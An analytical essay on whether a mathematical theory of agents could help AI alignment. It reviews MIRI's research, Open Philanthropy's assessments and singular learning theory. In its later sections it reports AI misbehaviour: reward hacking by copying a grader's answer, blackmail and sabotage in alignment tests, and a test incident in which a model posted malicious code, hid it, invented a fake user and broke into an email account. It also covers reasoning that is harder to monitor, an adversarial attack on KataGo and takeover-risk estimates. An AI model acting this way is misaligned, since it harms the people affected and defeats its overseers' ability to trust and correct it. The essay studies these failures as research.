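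In a simple example, four stick insects reproduce without males. Two are 8 cm long and have one surviving offspring each. The other two are 10 cm long and have two and four. The average length is 9 cm and the average number of offspring is 2. The covariance between length and number of offspring is 1. Dividing it by the average number of offspring gives 1/2, so if the offspring are exactly as long as their parents, the average length should rise by 1/2 cm. The two offspring of 8 cm and six of 10 cm do average 9.5 cm.

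The equation is exact, but it takes the numbers of offspring as given. If birds start to find long insects more easily next year, the short ones may have two and four offspring and the long ones one each. The average length then falls by half a centimetre, and the equation still holds. It doesn't predict which will happen, or explain why one of the long insects had twice as many offspring as the other.

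Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem has the same limitation. If the trait is fitness itself and offspring inherit it perfectly, the selection term becomes the variance of *w* divided by its average. For the stick insects this is 1.5/2, so average fitness rises by 0.75. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the variance that offspring inherit. It also covers only the direct effect of selection, so average fitness can still fall if, say, the food runs out.

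Evolutionary theory predicts much more once biologists add assumptions about how animals live. Fisher noticed that when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, since every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce more sons then have more grandchildren, so the shortage corrects itself. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton applied similar reasoning to wasps whose offspring mate only with others hatched in the same place. If *n* mothers lay their eggs there, the best proportion of sons is about (*n* − 1)/(2*n*), which is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as *n* grows. Some wasps roughly follow this rule, although nobody could use it to predict whether a particular wasp will survive until tomorrow.

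The same differences appear in theories of agents. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, much as any change in a population satisfies the Price equation, and neither fact rules anything out. The theorems about world models and power-seeking are more like Hamilton's rule, because they reach substantial conclusions from assumptions about the agent and its environment. But developers also want to know what a particular model will try to do, which is more like asking about a particular wasp. Even if a mathematical theory of agents exists, it may not answer that question, which is the one that matters most for alignment.

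### Is there a simple theory of all minds?

Kosoy also argues that we should expect a simple theory of intelligence because rationality includes the rules for finding correct theories, including those of physics, and is in that sense more fundamental than physics. The theory would describe the whole range of possible minds, of which a human brain is one arbitrary example, full of evolutionary accidents. Similarly, there may well be a fairly simple theory of which coastlines are possible, though nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa, which is just one of them.

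She points to computational learning theory, which proves how well certain algorithms learn. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is correct and a learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. To be 95 per cent sure that the chosen rule is wrong in at most 5 per cent of new cases, the learner needs

(ln 1,000 + ln 20)/0.05 ≈ 199 examples.

The number is the same whether the rules are about spam or skin diseases. But it is guaranteed only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and alignment is largely about cases that come from a different source.

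One sceptic replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but Volker Strassen found a less obvious way that takes seven. Using his method repeatedly to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods are even faster for enormous matrices, but far more complicated. The best algorithms for thinking might be equally hard to understand.

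Kosoy answered that mathematicians might still prove how fast matrix multiplication can be, or prove that better methods become more complicated without limit. Either result would be a theory of the subject, and she expects something similar for intelligence. Ngo thought such a theory might yield only conclusions like "agents do worse when other agents oppose them", which are true but don't help much with safety. Kosoy disagreed, especially for people who want to design a system from scratch. Her reply is strongest for them, because people working with an existing algorithm need to understand that particular algorithm, even if mathematicians understand algorithms well in general.

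The theory of computation is the most encouraging precedent. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) compares the field to computer science, where Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. A commenter replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that the comparison assumes agency will be too. Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel described computation in very different ways, but their descriptions turned out to cover the same functions, which was one sign that computation had a natural definition. Definitions of agency haven't converged like this, though researchers may need more time. For example, a thermostat gets the highest possible score on one measure of goal-directedness and fails another test.

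### How much can an imprecise theory support?

Demski says his work doesn't depend on the momentum view. In a comment quoted in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, he denies that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about agency, and AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while people are so confused. He compares the field to biology before Darwin, when a biologist who noticed similarities among animals had good reason to want an explanation, even though no explanation would include a neat formula for fitness.

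Darwin's theory is a good counterexample to the view that only subjects like momentum are worth theorizing about. But a theory can reduce confusion without helping anyone build a safe AI system, and Shah's objection is about that gap.

Complicated technology relies on many layers, each dependable enough that people working on the next can ignore how it works. Nobody could design a search engine while worrying about every logic gate. A programmer who adds two whole numbers in Python doesn't have to think about how the chip adds them, but in C, the programmer has to remember that a very large sum may not fit in the space set aside for it.

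Shah thinks that only very precise theories can support several layers. An imprecise theory can still help with things directly related to it. For example, anyone who knows that bacteria evolve can see why doctors shouldn't overuse antibiotics. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* turns this into a definition, on which a precise theory can support two or more levels of further work and an imprecise one at most one. *Something like realism about rationality*, an online summary of the debate, sets out Shah's argument as three premises:

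1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of agents.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

The levels in the second premise run from a theory of agents to machine learning methods, and then to AGI. Shah has only weak confidence in the last two premises.

The more levels a conclusion has to carry across, the less likely it is to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that a conclusion carries over from each level to the next 90 per cent of the time. It then holds across two steps 81 per cent of the time and across ten steps only 35 per cent. If it carries over 99.99 per cent of the time, it holds across ten steps 99.9 per cent of the time.

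But errors don't have to build up. Another participant in the debate pointed out that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because the designers allowed for failures. Suppose a part gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If three such parts vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The combination is more reliable than any of its parts, but its designers need to know roughly how often the parts fail and whether they fail together. Shah doubts that theories of agents will come with useful estimates of such errors, and notes that even theories of how neural networks generalise mostly don't.

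Demski's example of kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives, is a more direct challenge because it builds on fitness, the concept that was supposed to be imprecise. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the relative has to gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. Shah accepts that this sort of theory can be precise, because the equations work well once someone has estimated fitness. For a theory of agents, the corresponding inputs would include goals and beliefs. The third premise may therefore depend more on whether anyone can measure those inputs in a real system than on how elegant the mathematics is.

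Demski also questions whether safety requires such accurate predictions. Security engineers don't need an exact model of every attacker if their argument rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true. Shah replies that the assumptions have to be about the system that developers actually build, which brings back the problem of levels. He concedes that imprecise understanding is more useful if people have to get everything right before a sudden jump in capability, because they can learn less from experiments in that case.

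### Messy minds and orderly gases

Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology. According to Jessica Taylor's summary of his views, he bases this on the history of AI. Researchers often tried to work out how people do something and write it down as a clean procedure, but the most capable systems usually came from letting machines learn their own rules.

Some supporters of theory also expect the first powerful AI systems to be messy inside. Nate Soares predicted that the first minds humanity makes will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate part that contains the goal. So the two sides can agree about what is inside these systems and still disagree about theory. A messy system can still have a good theory, as physicists' excellent theory of gases shows.

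This is why John Wentworth's comparison with statistical mechanics is attractive. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, all moving differently, but its pressure hardly varies. An average over *N* independent molecules varies randomly by about 1/√*N* of its value. That is 10 per cent for 100 molecules and less than one part in 100 billion for a litre of air.

The averaging works because the molecules are nearly independent. The parts of an agent work together, so a small change can affect everything it does. Flipping the sign of a chess program's evaluation of positions makes it play to lose, even though nearly all of its code is unchanged. Physicists also knew which quantities to use, such as energy, which is conserved. Nobody has found an equivalent for agents. *Generalized Stat Mech*, an essay that supports looking for one, says that attempts to use these methods outside physics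 tend to be "pretty shallow and unsatisfying".

Wentworth's candidate is the natural abstraction, a summary of a system that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. For example, temperature and pressure capture nearly all the information about a gas that reaches distant objects. In AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth discusses his plan to use such abstractions to understand agency. If very different minds settle on the same abstractions, a theory could describe an AI system's goals in terms people already understand. But critics point out that today's AI systems all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so similarities between them may come from shared data rather than from a law about minds.

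### One kind of intelligence or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, find a similar split across AI research. Realists think intelligence is a single process that scientists can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to its own environment, with no common scale. When larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better results on particular tests. Realists also tend to look for one solution to alignment, while pluralists want different safeguards for different uses.

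One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which keeps track of how far and in which direction it has walked. After going 30 m east and 40 m north, it can head straight home, 50 m away. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would work much worse than following landmarks. Realists answer that ants and people are solving the same problem, finding a good path, by different means. Pluralists reply that the "problem" exists only in the observer's mind.

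This example seems to favor the realists, because sailors also added up distances and directions before satellite navigation. But the mathematics doesn't explain how the ant measures distance. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested this in 2006 by fitting stilts to ants that had already walked to some food. On the way home the ants went too far, which suggests that they had been counting their steps. A general theory of navigation describes what the ant achieves, but predicting this mistake requires knowing how the ant measures distance. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has its own problem, because if every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

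Language models have given both sides new evidence. In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether capable minds must share certain deep patterns of problem-solving. Yudkowsky argued that a system which learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have much in common, and that many abilities which look separate are connected in the same way. He noted that GPT-3 had generalised even more widely, and from a simpler design, than he had once argued such systems would. Ngo replied that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without pursuing goals much at all. Developers have since deliberately turned language models into agents, so the existence of these agents doesn't show that better reasoning leads to goals.

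Cole Wyeth, who has also studied AIXI's failures, describes a more specific test in a comment under Altair's essay. He predicted that ordinary language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at AIXI's kind of prediction when tested on data from random programs. He reports that they apparently are. He calls the link to the ideal "very loose", but his prediction came from theory.

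In 2025, Ngo wrote that he now holds a view very close to the realism he had criticised, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

A general theory of agents could be correct and still leave out a lot. It could miss habits like the attraction to useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, because such habits depend on what a particular system learned.

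## Whether the theory would apply to trained AI systems

A correct theory of agents could still be useless to developers if nobody can connect its terms to the networks developers train. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's funder, raises this worry throughout an assessment of MIRI's research that it made in 2016 and revised a year later.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. The fifth result was an unpublished version of logical induction, which MIRI presented in person to Christiano and Dewey. No outsider reviewed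 it because MIRI wanted it kept confidential.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the reviewer of a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who thought that few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged the whole output to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that prediction was right, the lukewarm reviews are weaker evidence about the work's quality than they seem.

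The advisers' view of the work's relevance has held up better. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and all the leading AI systems use deep learning.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. In 2017 an outstanding machine learning researcher sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction, and it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Logical induction, which most of the original reviewers had never seen, did the most to change Open Philanthropy's mind. It now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, though the balance of its advisers' opinions still left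 it sceptical.

### From 25 per cent to 10

In the 2017 essay that gave his four-step version of MIRI's argument, Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25 per cent.

Dewey then lowered his estimate because so few AI researchers championed the work. MIRI's unusual style might have put them off, but academics had taken up other topics MIRI promoted, such as how to keep an AI system open to correction. He admitted that this kind of evidence can mislead, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, and he thought it was good philosophy. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research.

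But Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that some other research under way was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback. If the theory were worthless whenever that was true, his estimate would have dropped to 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. His actual estimate was about 10 per cent, possibly because he thought parts of the theory, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be prerequisites for the other approach. He still wanted to fund some work on the theory, since a 10 per cent chance of being very helpful is attractive in a subject that few others would fund.

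Dewey had four reasons for starting as low as 25 per cent:

- He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and it hadn't helped.
- Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning in such terms had generally learned little from it.
- Applying the axioms might take too much computation, and a cheaper approximation might lose the properties that made them attractive.
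- The concepts might not match. One can describe a network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but the description may not help anyone see how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey said he had gathered no evidence about approximation. Later work gives his worry some support, since the guarantee that ideal agents can predict one another would probably not hold for practical approximations of those agents.

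### Shannon, Bayes and Pearl

Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it added little for anyone who knew its parts. It combines ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through a tree of possible moves. He considered the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing, Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl a better example of useful basic theory.

Shannon's theory of information applies directly to language models. Pre-training minimises a model's average surprise, which is a quantity from that theory. The theory also sets a lower limit on this average. For example, if the next token is equally likely to be either of two words, no model can get its average surprise below 1 bit.

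Bayes's theorem explains a common trick in training. Developers often penalise large weights by minimising

total surprise + *c* × Σ*w*²,

where the sum runs over the weights *w*. Someone who applies Bayes's theorem, and assumes beforehand that the weights follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, ends up minimising exactly this expression, with *c* = 1/(2σ²) if surprise uses natural logarithms. A σ of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 and a σ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 50. The theorem turns an arbitrary-looking setting into a statement about how large the developer expects the weights to be.

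Pearl used causal models to work out when people can infer the effect of an action from data they collected without taking that action. MacDermott and colleagues use the same kind of model in their measure of goal-directedness.

These precedents weaken Dewey's first reason because they show that mathematics can help people who train AI systems without describing how any particular system thinks. But Shannon's and Bayes's results are useful because developers can measure the quantities involved, such as the probability a model assigns to a word. Nobody can yet measure a model's goals that way. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, and he thought logical uncertainty might play a similar role, but he considered this a much weaker case for HRAD than MIRI's.

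His objections also apply less to theorems that don't require a system to resemble an ideal, such as Richens and colleagues' result about world models. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes another in the slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*. One person might ask an assistant how to upset a co-worker, while another asks how a co-worker might try to upset them, so they can prepare. A full answer to the second question would also help an attacker who pretends to be the victim. Conitzer and colleagues prove that an assistant that can't tell who is asking can't give maximal help to people with good intentions without also giving it to people with bad ones. The result applies to any such assistant, including a neural network.

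Such results cover only part of what MIRI wanted. Conitzer also asks whether researchers move between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models "a bit too easily", and whether agency is a good abstraction for the purpose.

### Reasoning that nobody designed

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, gave another account of its reasons. She distinguished an AI system's top-level reasoning, which works in ways its designers understand, from its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers don't understand as an algorithm.

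AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has plenty of both. At the top level, it searches through possible continuations and decides which move to examine next by giving each one the score

average result so far + *c* × hunch × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move).

The "hunch" is a probability from a neural network that has learned which moves look promising. Suppose *c* is 1 and AlphaGo is comparing two moves:

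| | Hunch | Tries | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Move B | 0.1 | 19 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The program examines B next, although the network rates A much higher. Anyone who reads the code can see why, and can also find the line that counts a win as 1. Nobody wrote down why the network gave A a score of 0.6, so the reasoning behind that score is subsystem reasoning.

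Understanding the top level of a system is not enough to make it reliable. KataGo is a later Go program with a similar design. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games at settings where it normally plays far better than people. One trick made KataGo misjudge large circular groups of stones. KataGo's goal and search were public, and the flaw was in its network. KataGo failed to achieve the intended goal, though, which is a different problem from pursuing the wrong one.

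A language model has much less at the top level. Its designers understand next-token prediction, the rule that adjusts the weights, and the reward used in reinforcement learning, but they didn't write a procedure for choosing actions by their consequences. The plan o3 made to copy the grader's answer instead of writing a fast kernel came entirely from subsystem reasoning.

In Taylor's version of MIRI's concern, the first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will reason well about consequences, but ordinary AI development won't put this reasoning at the top level. It will therefore appear in a subsystem, with a goal that is in some sense random. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and get developers to build AI around it. Soares didn't think developers needed to understand this core to build a capable system. He would have been less worried if they had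 needed to, because then nobody could build a dangerous system without understanding the core.

Taylor described three other options. People could keep AI systems as limited tools and do the consequential reasoning themselves. They could hope that top-level reasoning would stay dominant, as she thought it was in AlphaGo. Or they could learn to align a messy system whose best reasoning happens in a subsystem, which was Christiano's programme. She also conceded that MIRI's choice of topics, such as decision theory, rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

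Companies have ended up with the messy system, so part of Taylor's concern looks prescient. But there is also no obvious way to apply MIRI's solution to such a system, because a theory of good reasoning helps most when someone is writing the reasoning procedure. To use the theory on a language model, researchers would first have to find the parts of the model that correspond to those in the theory.

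They are some way from doing that. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's interpretability research, still says that nobody really knows how large language models work inside. A model's written reasoning offers a partial view, but that view may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

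Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey explains that it now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in 2025. These changes don't show that full understanding is impossible, but they leave fewer people working on the understanding of mechanisms needed to fit a theory of agents to a real network.

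### Has training made the theory unnecessary?

Dewey's final step, from 20 to 10 per cent, depended on how he expected researchers to train AI systems. He expected them to train systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would need a series of steps that people had endorsed. He also wanted systems to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or the stakes were high. He did not think any of this was many orders of magnitude harder than what machine learning could already do.

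Part of this has proved correct. Pre-training on human text gives models a good grasp of what people value. This had looked very hard to achieve when leading systems learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who changed their minds because of this kind of progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If models inherit human-like motives from text, Taylor's description of the goal they learn as "random" is also too pessimistic.

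But developers haven't followed Dewey's plan closely. Much of today's reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, whereas he wanted people to approve of the reasoning itself.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that training of roughly the kind he wanted can work. It studies invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but these scenarios required it to use tools. Kutasov and colleagues think it fell back on its pre-training and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

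They tried several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| A similar amount, with responses that discuss the ethics | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | About 1% |

The most surprising result came from the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios like the test, and it also did best on a broader set of checks. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19 per cent.

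Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the blackmail scores would have seen no important difference between the two models.

Lindsey is gloomier, writing seven months later that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some training carries over to very different situations and much of it doesn't. Anthropic finds out which training carries over by trying it. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work and would welcome a more fundamental understanding. They also don't claim that these methods would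 stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

A similar failure appeared later in the summer. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a Claude model with live internet access posted malicious code to a public software project. According to Christiano's account in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), it then hid what it had done, invented a second user to pressure the project's maintainers, and broke into an email account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to lax security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for testing. Even so, the model in AISI's test was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after adopting Kutasov and colleagues'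 methods.

Dewey based his optimism about training largely on Christiano's writing, so Christiano's own views matter here. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them could not. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. According to Patel's summary, Christiano believes that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

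Critics of agent foundations can fairly point out that all the measured progress came from training. Kutasov and colleagues' recipe does not rely on decision theory or logical induction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned". Few supporters of MIRI would have predicted that in 2017.

Supporters can reply that Hubinger is still very worried about future models, and that the success so far comes from the easier part of the problem. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the work is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Supporters can also point out that the models still do harm for the sake of a narrow task, the sort of failure supporters expected.

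The bad news about training doesn't do as much for the theory as they might hope. If training turned out to be hopeless, that would only undo Dewey's last step and bring him back to 20 per cent. Meanwhile, his 25 per cent for applicability ought to have fallen, because he said that much of it came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that he had given a 40 per cent chance to very different systems, with a 45 per cent chance that the theory applied to them, and only a 12 per cent chance that it applied to systems like those of 2017:

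0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.12 ≈ 0.25.

Someone who is now sure that advanced AI will be a trained neural network would keep only the 12 per cent. Reducing that figure because the approach has few advocates, as Dewey did, gives about 10 per cent, even if no other method works. Christiano's alarm is a reason to want another approach, but it isn't evidence that this one would work for trained networks.

### Starting from how systems learn

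Theorists could also start with training. Training data shows how a model should behave only on the examples in the data, and infinitely many rules fit those examples but differ elsewhere. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* asks what determines which of these rules a network learns, and whether a few measurable quantities could predict the outcome of a training run. Levine wants much the same kind of theory.

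Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, looks for mathematical guarantees about agents that have to learn what their world is like. Kosoy also published a result in 2019 about traps, which are actions that do irreversible damage. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. Without such an assumption, an agent on its own may have no safe way to learn. For example, if one of two unmarked valves turns on the heating and the other floods the building, a robot that tries one has an even chance of causing a flood.

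Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to a human adviser. She assumes that the adviser never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of picking the best action. The agent learns from the adviser which actions are safe, then works out which of those is best. She proves that even with a mediocre adviser, the agent's average shortfall compared with the best possible policy shrinks towards zero as the time it plans for grows. Her mathematical approach is similar to Dewey's suggestion that AI systems should check with people in unfamiliar situations, so in this case the theory supports learning from people.

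The proof covers only worlds with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and its agent chooses actions by an explicit algorithm that no language model follows. AISI's list of open problems includes finding guarantees of this general kind for agents that could run on the hardware that companies use.

Singular learning theory starts from the networks instead. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Consider two tiny models with two weights each, *a* and *b*, and suppose that the right answer is always zero. One model multiplies its input by *a* × *b*, so its average squared error is *a*²*b*². The other multiplies one input by *a* and a second, independent input by *b*, then adds the results, so its error is *a*² + *b*². (The inputs have an average of zero and a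 variance of 1.) If someone picks both weights at random between −1 and 1, the chance of an error below 0.0001 is

Multiplying: 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 5.6 per cent

Adding: π × 0.0001/4 ≈ 0.008 per cent.

Both models have two weights, but good settings are about 700 times as common in the model that multiplies, because only one weight needs to be close to zero. Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly good settings become rare as the permitted error shrinks. It is 1/2 for the model that multiplies and 1 for the model that adds.

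He proved that λ affects what a Bayesian learner comes to believe. After *n* examples, the weight it gives to a family of solutions is roughly proportional to

e^(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ),

where *L* is the family's average surprise on the examples. If two families fit the data equally well and their coefficients differ by 1/2, then after 10,000 examples the learner favours the one with the lower coefficient by about √10,000, or 100 to 1.

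This could matter a great deal for alignment because an intended goal and a loophole like the one o3 found may fit the training data equally well, and the theory might predict which of them a model will learn. But nobody has measured λ for anything as complicated as a goal, and developers train networks by adjusting weights step by step, which isn't Bayesian learning.

Researchers have started with small models. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient repeatedly while they trained a two-layer language model. Changes in the coefficient marked stages of learning, in which the model first learned common word pairs and later learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. AISI asks whether the same measurements could reveal when a large model becomes less honest, which is still unknown.

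Kosoy's theorem is about agents with goals, but it doesn't apply to the networks people train. Watanabe's theorem applies to networks but doesn't mention goals. To predict what a trained system will pursue, developers would need a theory that covers both. That theory might draw more on the study of learning than on the study of ideal agents. In that case, the critics would have been right about where to look for it, and MIRI would have been right that it was missing.

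## How theory could be checked without the systems it describes

Nobody can test a theory of superintelligent agents on a superintelligent agent, and trying would be too dangerous if MIRI is right about the risk. Theorists therefore need another way to find out when they are wrong. Altair, who has worked on agent foundations for several years, wrote in 2025 that he finds it hard even to think of an experiment that would help him.

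### Why Altair runs no experiments

Scientists look for a theory that explains what they have observed, and they trust it more if it correctly predicts something new. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair thinks many people misunderstand agent foundations because it is neither science nor mathematics in these senses. He wants to understand something real, but he works almost entirely with mathematics, reading books and trying to prove theorems, and he is still working out which mathematical objects to study. When people ask about experiments, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered together a prototype.

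One of his reasons is that powerful agents don't exist yet. He expects them to be deadly by default, so building one just to study it would make no sense, and he thinks today's models don't display what he wants to understand. He also thinks he has enough data. Chemists had to infer the laws of matter from many observations, but he says people already know the laws underlying AI, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them. He compares this to a conjecture that follows from the axioms but that nobody has proved yet.

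Even if Altair is right that people's ignorance about agents is a kind of logical uncertainty, that isn't a good reason to avoid experiments. The digits of π also follow from a definition, but people find the millionth one by running a program. Training a network and watching what it does is likewise a way to find out what follows from known laws, and often the easiest. Altair's argument is stronger for systems that nobody can safely run.

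### Objections and replies

In the top comment under the essay, an anonymous critic argues that only experiments can connect this mathematics to reality. The critic points out that people and current AI models are already agents of a sort, and that researchers can easily question the models as often as they like. If a theory makes no predictions about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI systems. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others. A theory of agency should explain which ways, and the critic doubts that anyone can work this out without more data.

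The critic's other main argument is that people remember the rare cases where elegant mathematics proved useful. Mathematicians produce a great deal of elegant work, and nearly all of it never has a practical use. In one favourite story, a journalist asked Einstein what he would have done if observations had contradicted general relativity, and he said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

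Einstein checked his theory without a new experiment, using an old observation of Mercury. The planet's orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained. In 1913 an earlier version of Einstein's theory accounted for 18 of them. The final version, in November 1915, accounted for all 43, more than three years before Arthur Eddington's team photographed the eclipse that made the theory famous.

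A commenter, aysja, defends work from first principles with a long list of successes, including Galileo's ideas about relative motion, Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be a kind of irregular crystal, and Rolf Landauer's limit on computation. In 1961 Landauer calculated that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Experimenters confirmed this only in 2012. aysja adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a low success rate matters less if the successes are very valuable.

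The critic answers that these ideas became reliable because scientists tested them and threw out the ones that failed. That seems right, but it's an argument for testing theories eventually, which Altair agrees with. He replies that by "experiment" he meant things like running PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train networks. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable timetable for basic research, but it gives outsiders no way to tell slow progress from none.

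Another commenter, Nate Showell, compares the field to string theory, in which physicists try to explain all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. The strings would be clearly detectable only at energies about a quadrillion times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. Showell thinks both fields have chosen subjects that nobody can test, and that they use related things that can be observed, such as known particles or existing AI models, mainly for fitting their theories afterwards.

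Altair says he wants a theory of agency in general, not one of idealised superintelligence, and he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell says he would like to see some of those predictions. Altair's answer is good, but it fits awkwardly with his essay. If the theory will make predictions about today's models, experiments on those models can count against it.

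One commenter in the discussion defends string theory as compatible with everything physicists have observed, and another replies that this is true of many different versions of it. A third says the real test is whether a version gives the right particle masses, which are hard to calculate. Theories of agents face a similar problem, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

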